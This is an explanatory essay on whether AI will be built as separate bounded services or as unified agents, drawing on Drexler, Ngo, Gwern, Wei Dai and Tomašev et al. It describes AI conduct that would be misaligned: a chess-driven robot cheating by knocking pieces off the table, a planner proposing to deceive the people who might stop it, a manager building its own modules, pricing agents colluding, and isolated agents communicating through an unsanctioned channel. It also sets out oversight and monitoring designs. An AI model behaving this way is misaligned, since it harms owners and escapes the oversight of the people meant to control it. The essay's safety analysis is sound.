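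Ngo's example is the essay in which he makes this argument. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, often revise that impression, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split that understanding between services, or how one service could pass it on to another that wrote the essay. People also use mostly the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services needed similar abilities, merging the services would probably be more efficient.

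He objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and what passes between modules. He expects systems that learn these things for themselves to do better, though he doesn't claim that an AGI can't be modular. Shah has a similar doubt. He expects services to come first, but thinks a single end-to-end system will outperform them at most tasks once somebody can build one. The evidence from robots, such as the TiPToP trials, is more mixed than these predictions suggest.

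Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a related argument about a different proposal. A tool AI only supplies information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, and people decide what to do with it. An agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will win economically because waiting for people is slow. If people's decisions take up a share $h$ of the total time, and the AI's part of the work becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

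$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If people account for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. In Gwern's example, a trading firm slowed by people in this way would be at a crippling disadvantage.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players use chess engines during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the human players' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

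Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to use other software. In principle, an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can just give answers, as a tool does, whenever acting doesn't help. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting helps.

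These arguments are stronger against tools than against services. Drexler's services can act, for instance by steering a car, so Gwern's reasoning doesn't imply that one agent must have every ability. It does suggest that companies will be tempted to let AI systems act without human approval.

Drexler answers that the temptation to hand control to AI depends on the decision. People may well do so when reaction time matters. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave more time, so people can evaluate an AI's advice and have little reason to give up control. He also thinks customers want particular services, such as a car journey or a spacecraft design, and that an agent that rewrites itself would give them nothing extra.

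Ngo doubts that strategic decisions will stay with people. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's advice or on another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then combine its AI systems and give them an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. So they disagree partly about what companies and governments will choose to do, which can't be determined from facts about AI architecture.

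### When the combination behaves like an agent

A system made of separate modules needs an overseer to choose which ones to use for a new task. Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out plans over long periods. An overseer with a goal could use every module to pursue it, even if each module was bounded and safe.

An overseer doesn't have to be intelligent to cause trouble. Suppose an engineer wants the humanoid to play better chess and adds a short program that picks whichever physical action leads to the best score from the chess engine. In a game the robot is losing, its best legal move might leave it slightly behind, while knocking the owner's queen off the table would give it a winning position. The program would then make the robot knock the queen off the table.

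The recogniser identified the board position correctly, the engine scored both positions correctly, and the walking controller moved the arm as instructed. The engine alone couldn't cheat, because it can output only legal moves. Its developers meant the score to describe a position, but the engineer turned it into a goal by connecting it to the arm. The robot now behaves as though its aim were to hide the owner's pieces.

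Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services. The dispute would then be about whether the overseer's job can be divided among them without making the system uncompetitive. The same problem arose with the router in the case of the crushed rook.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why somebody wouldn't make an agent by joining services together. One of the services might be a long-term planner. It could respond to a request for a way to cure cancer with a plan that involved deceiving the people who might stop it, or even human extinction. The planner's bounded task would end when it output the plan, and another service could carry it out.

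Shah replied that the dangerous goals would then be in the plan, where people could look for them, rather than hidden inside the planner. He thought this made the problem easier but admitted he couldn't really say why. Wei Dai had already allowed for people who would reject a bad plan. His example was somebody in a hurry who had removed the step that made plans readable and sent the plans straight to other machines.

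Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that people could combine services into a unified AGI, that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevents it. But he expects bad interactions between services to be routine, so researchers will have plenty of experience with them before the services become very powerful. That is reasonable for failures the owner would notice at once, like the one with the queen, but less reassuring for a plan whose harmful steps come late or look harmless.

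### Weaker parts and a more dangerous manager

The writer who paired ChatGPT with Stockfish also considered what modular AI might mean for safety, and called the ideas highly speculative. Several of them are hopeful:

- Dividing the available computing power among many modules might leave each one less intelligent than a single system would be. If an AI needs a certain level of intelligence to escape human control, none of the modules might reach it.
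- A collection of fairly limited systems might be good enough for nearly everything people want, so that they stop there.
- A module that did go wrong might be brilliant in one field and ignorant elsewhere. One module could be an expert on planetary motion while 99% of the others didn't know that the Earth goes round the Sun.
- Modules with different goals might work against each other.

The same writer saw two dangers. An unintelligent manager in charge of extremely effective tools could go wrong and do a lot of damage before people stopped it, even if it lacked the general ability to defeat them in the end. The manager might also start to modify its modules and build new ones. It could then learn to improve itself, or make new agents for harmful purposes.

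In Drexler's model, services also build new modules, but the service that develops them is separate from the services that act in the world. A manager that builds its own modules does both jobs. The safety his model provides therefore depends on people keeping development and action separate, even though this might slow them down.

One reader of the essay replied that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, is clearly low "as long as there is not integration". This is plausible for modules that stay separate. But a robot would need integration to do the errand, and people can connect systems that the engineers left separate by copying the output of one into another.

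### Safeguards for groups of agents

Tomašev and colleagues expect that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, and they argue that groups of agents can behave harmfully in ways nobody could predict from the individual members. For example, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high together without communicating, by reacting to the market. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many agents each contribute a little to the harm.

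They propose making each agent safe and also governing what happens between agents. Their proposal has four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents deal with each other | Controlled connections to the outside world, verified identities, automatic halts |
| Safety of each agent | Require minimum standards before an agent can take part | Resistance to manipulation, reliable ways to stop it |
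| Monitoring | Notice problems that nobody foresaw | Tests of whole groups, independent human overseers, tools for tracing causes |
| Regulation | Hold people and companies responsible | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Some of the measures apply specifically to combinations. Stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already passed work to others, so overseers would also have to track and stop the delegated work. Monitors would look for groups of agents that suddenly become much better at solving problems, especially if they are also acquiring resources. Some thresholds for triggering an investigation would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

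The layers are meant to cover for each other. If each of the four missed one dangerous event in ten, and their failures were independent, all four would miss only one in 10,000:

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

If the same events defeated every layer, the layers together would still miss one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework would be robust if the failures were largely uncorrelated, but they haven't tested whether that condition holds.

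They also think that a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate messages and transactions more easily than the inner workings of one mind. But agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and each connection that lets them do so is another way for harm to spread. People who approve important actions may get more requests than they can check. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Whoever controls the monitoring could abuse it, and many of the proposed measures don't yet exist in practice.

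Keeping agents apart can also fail. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanging messages through an unsanctioned channel. However, these were general-purpose models, not narrow modules.

A household robot with five modules needs far fewer safeguards than a market full of agents. Its engineers could record every signal that passes between modules, test the whole robot in furnished rooms, and allow only certain modules to send commands to the legs. They could also add a separate program that stops the robot when something under its foot is warm or moves. This program would need its own sensor in the foot, because if it relied on the recogniser's labels, it would receive the word "blanket", just as the planner did, and let the robot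 take the step.
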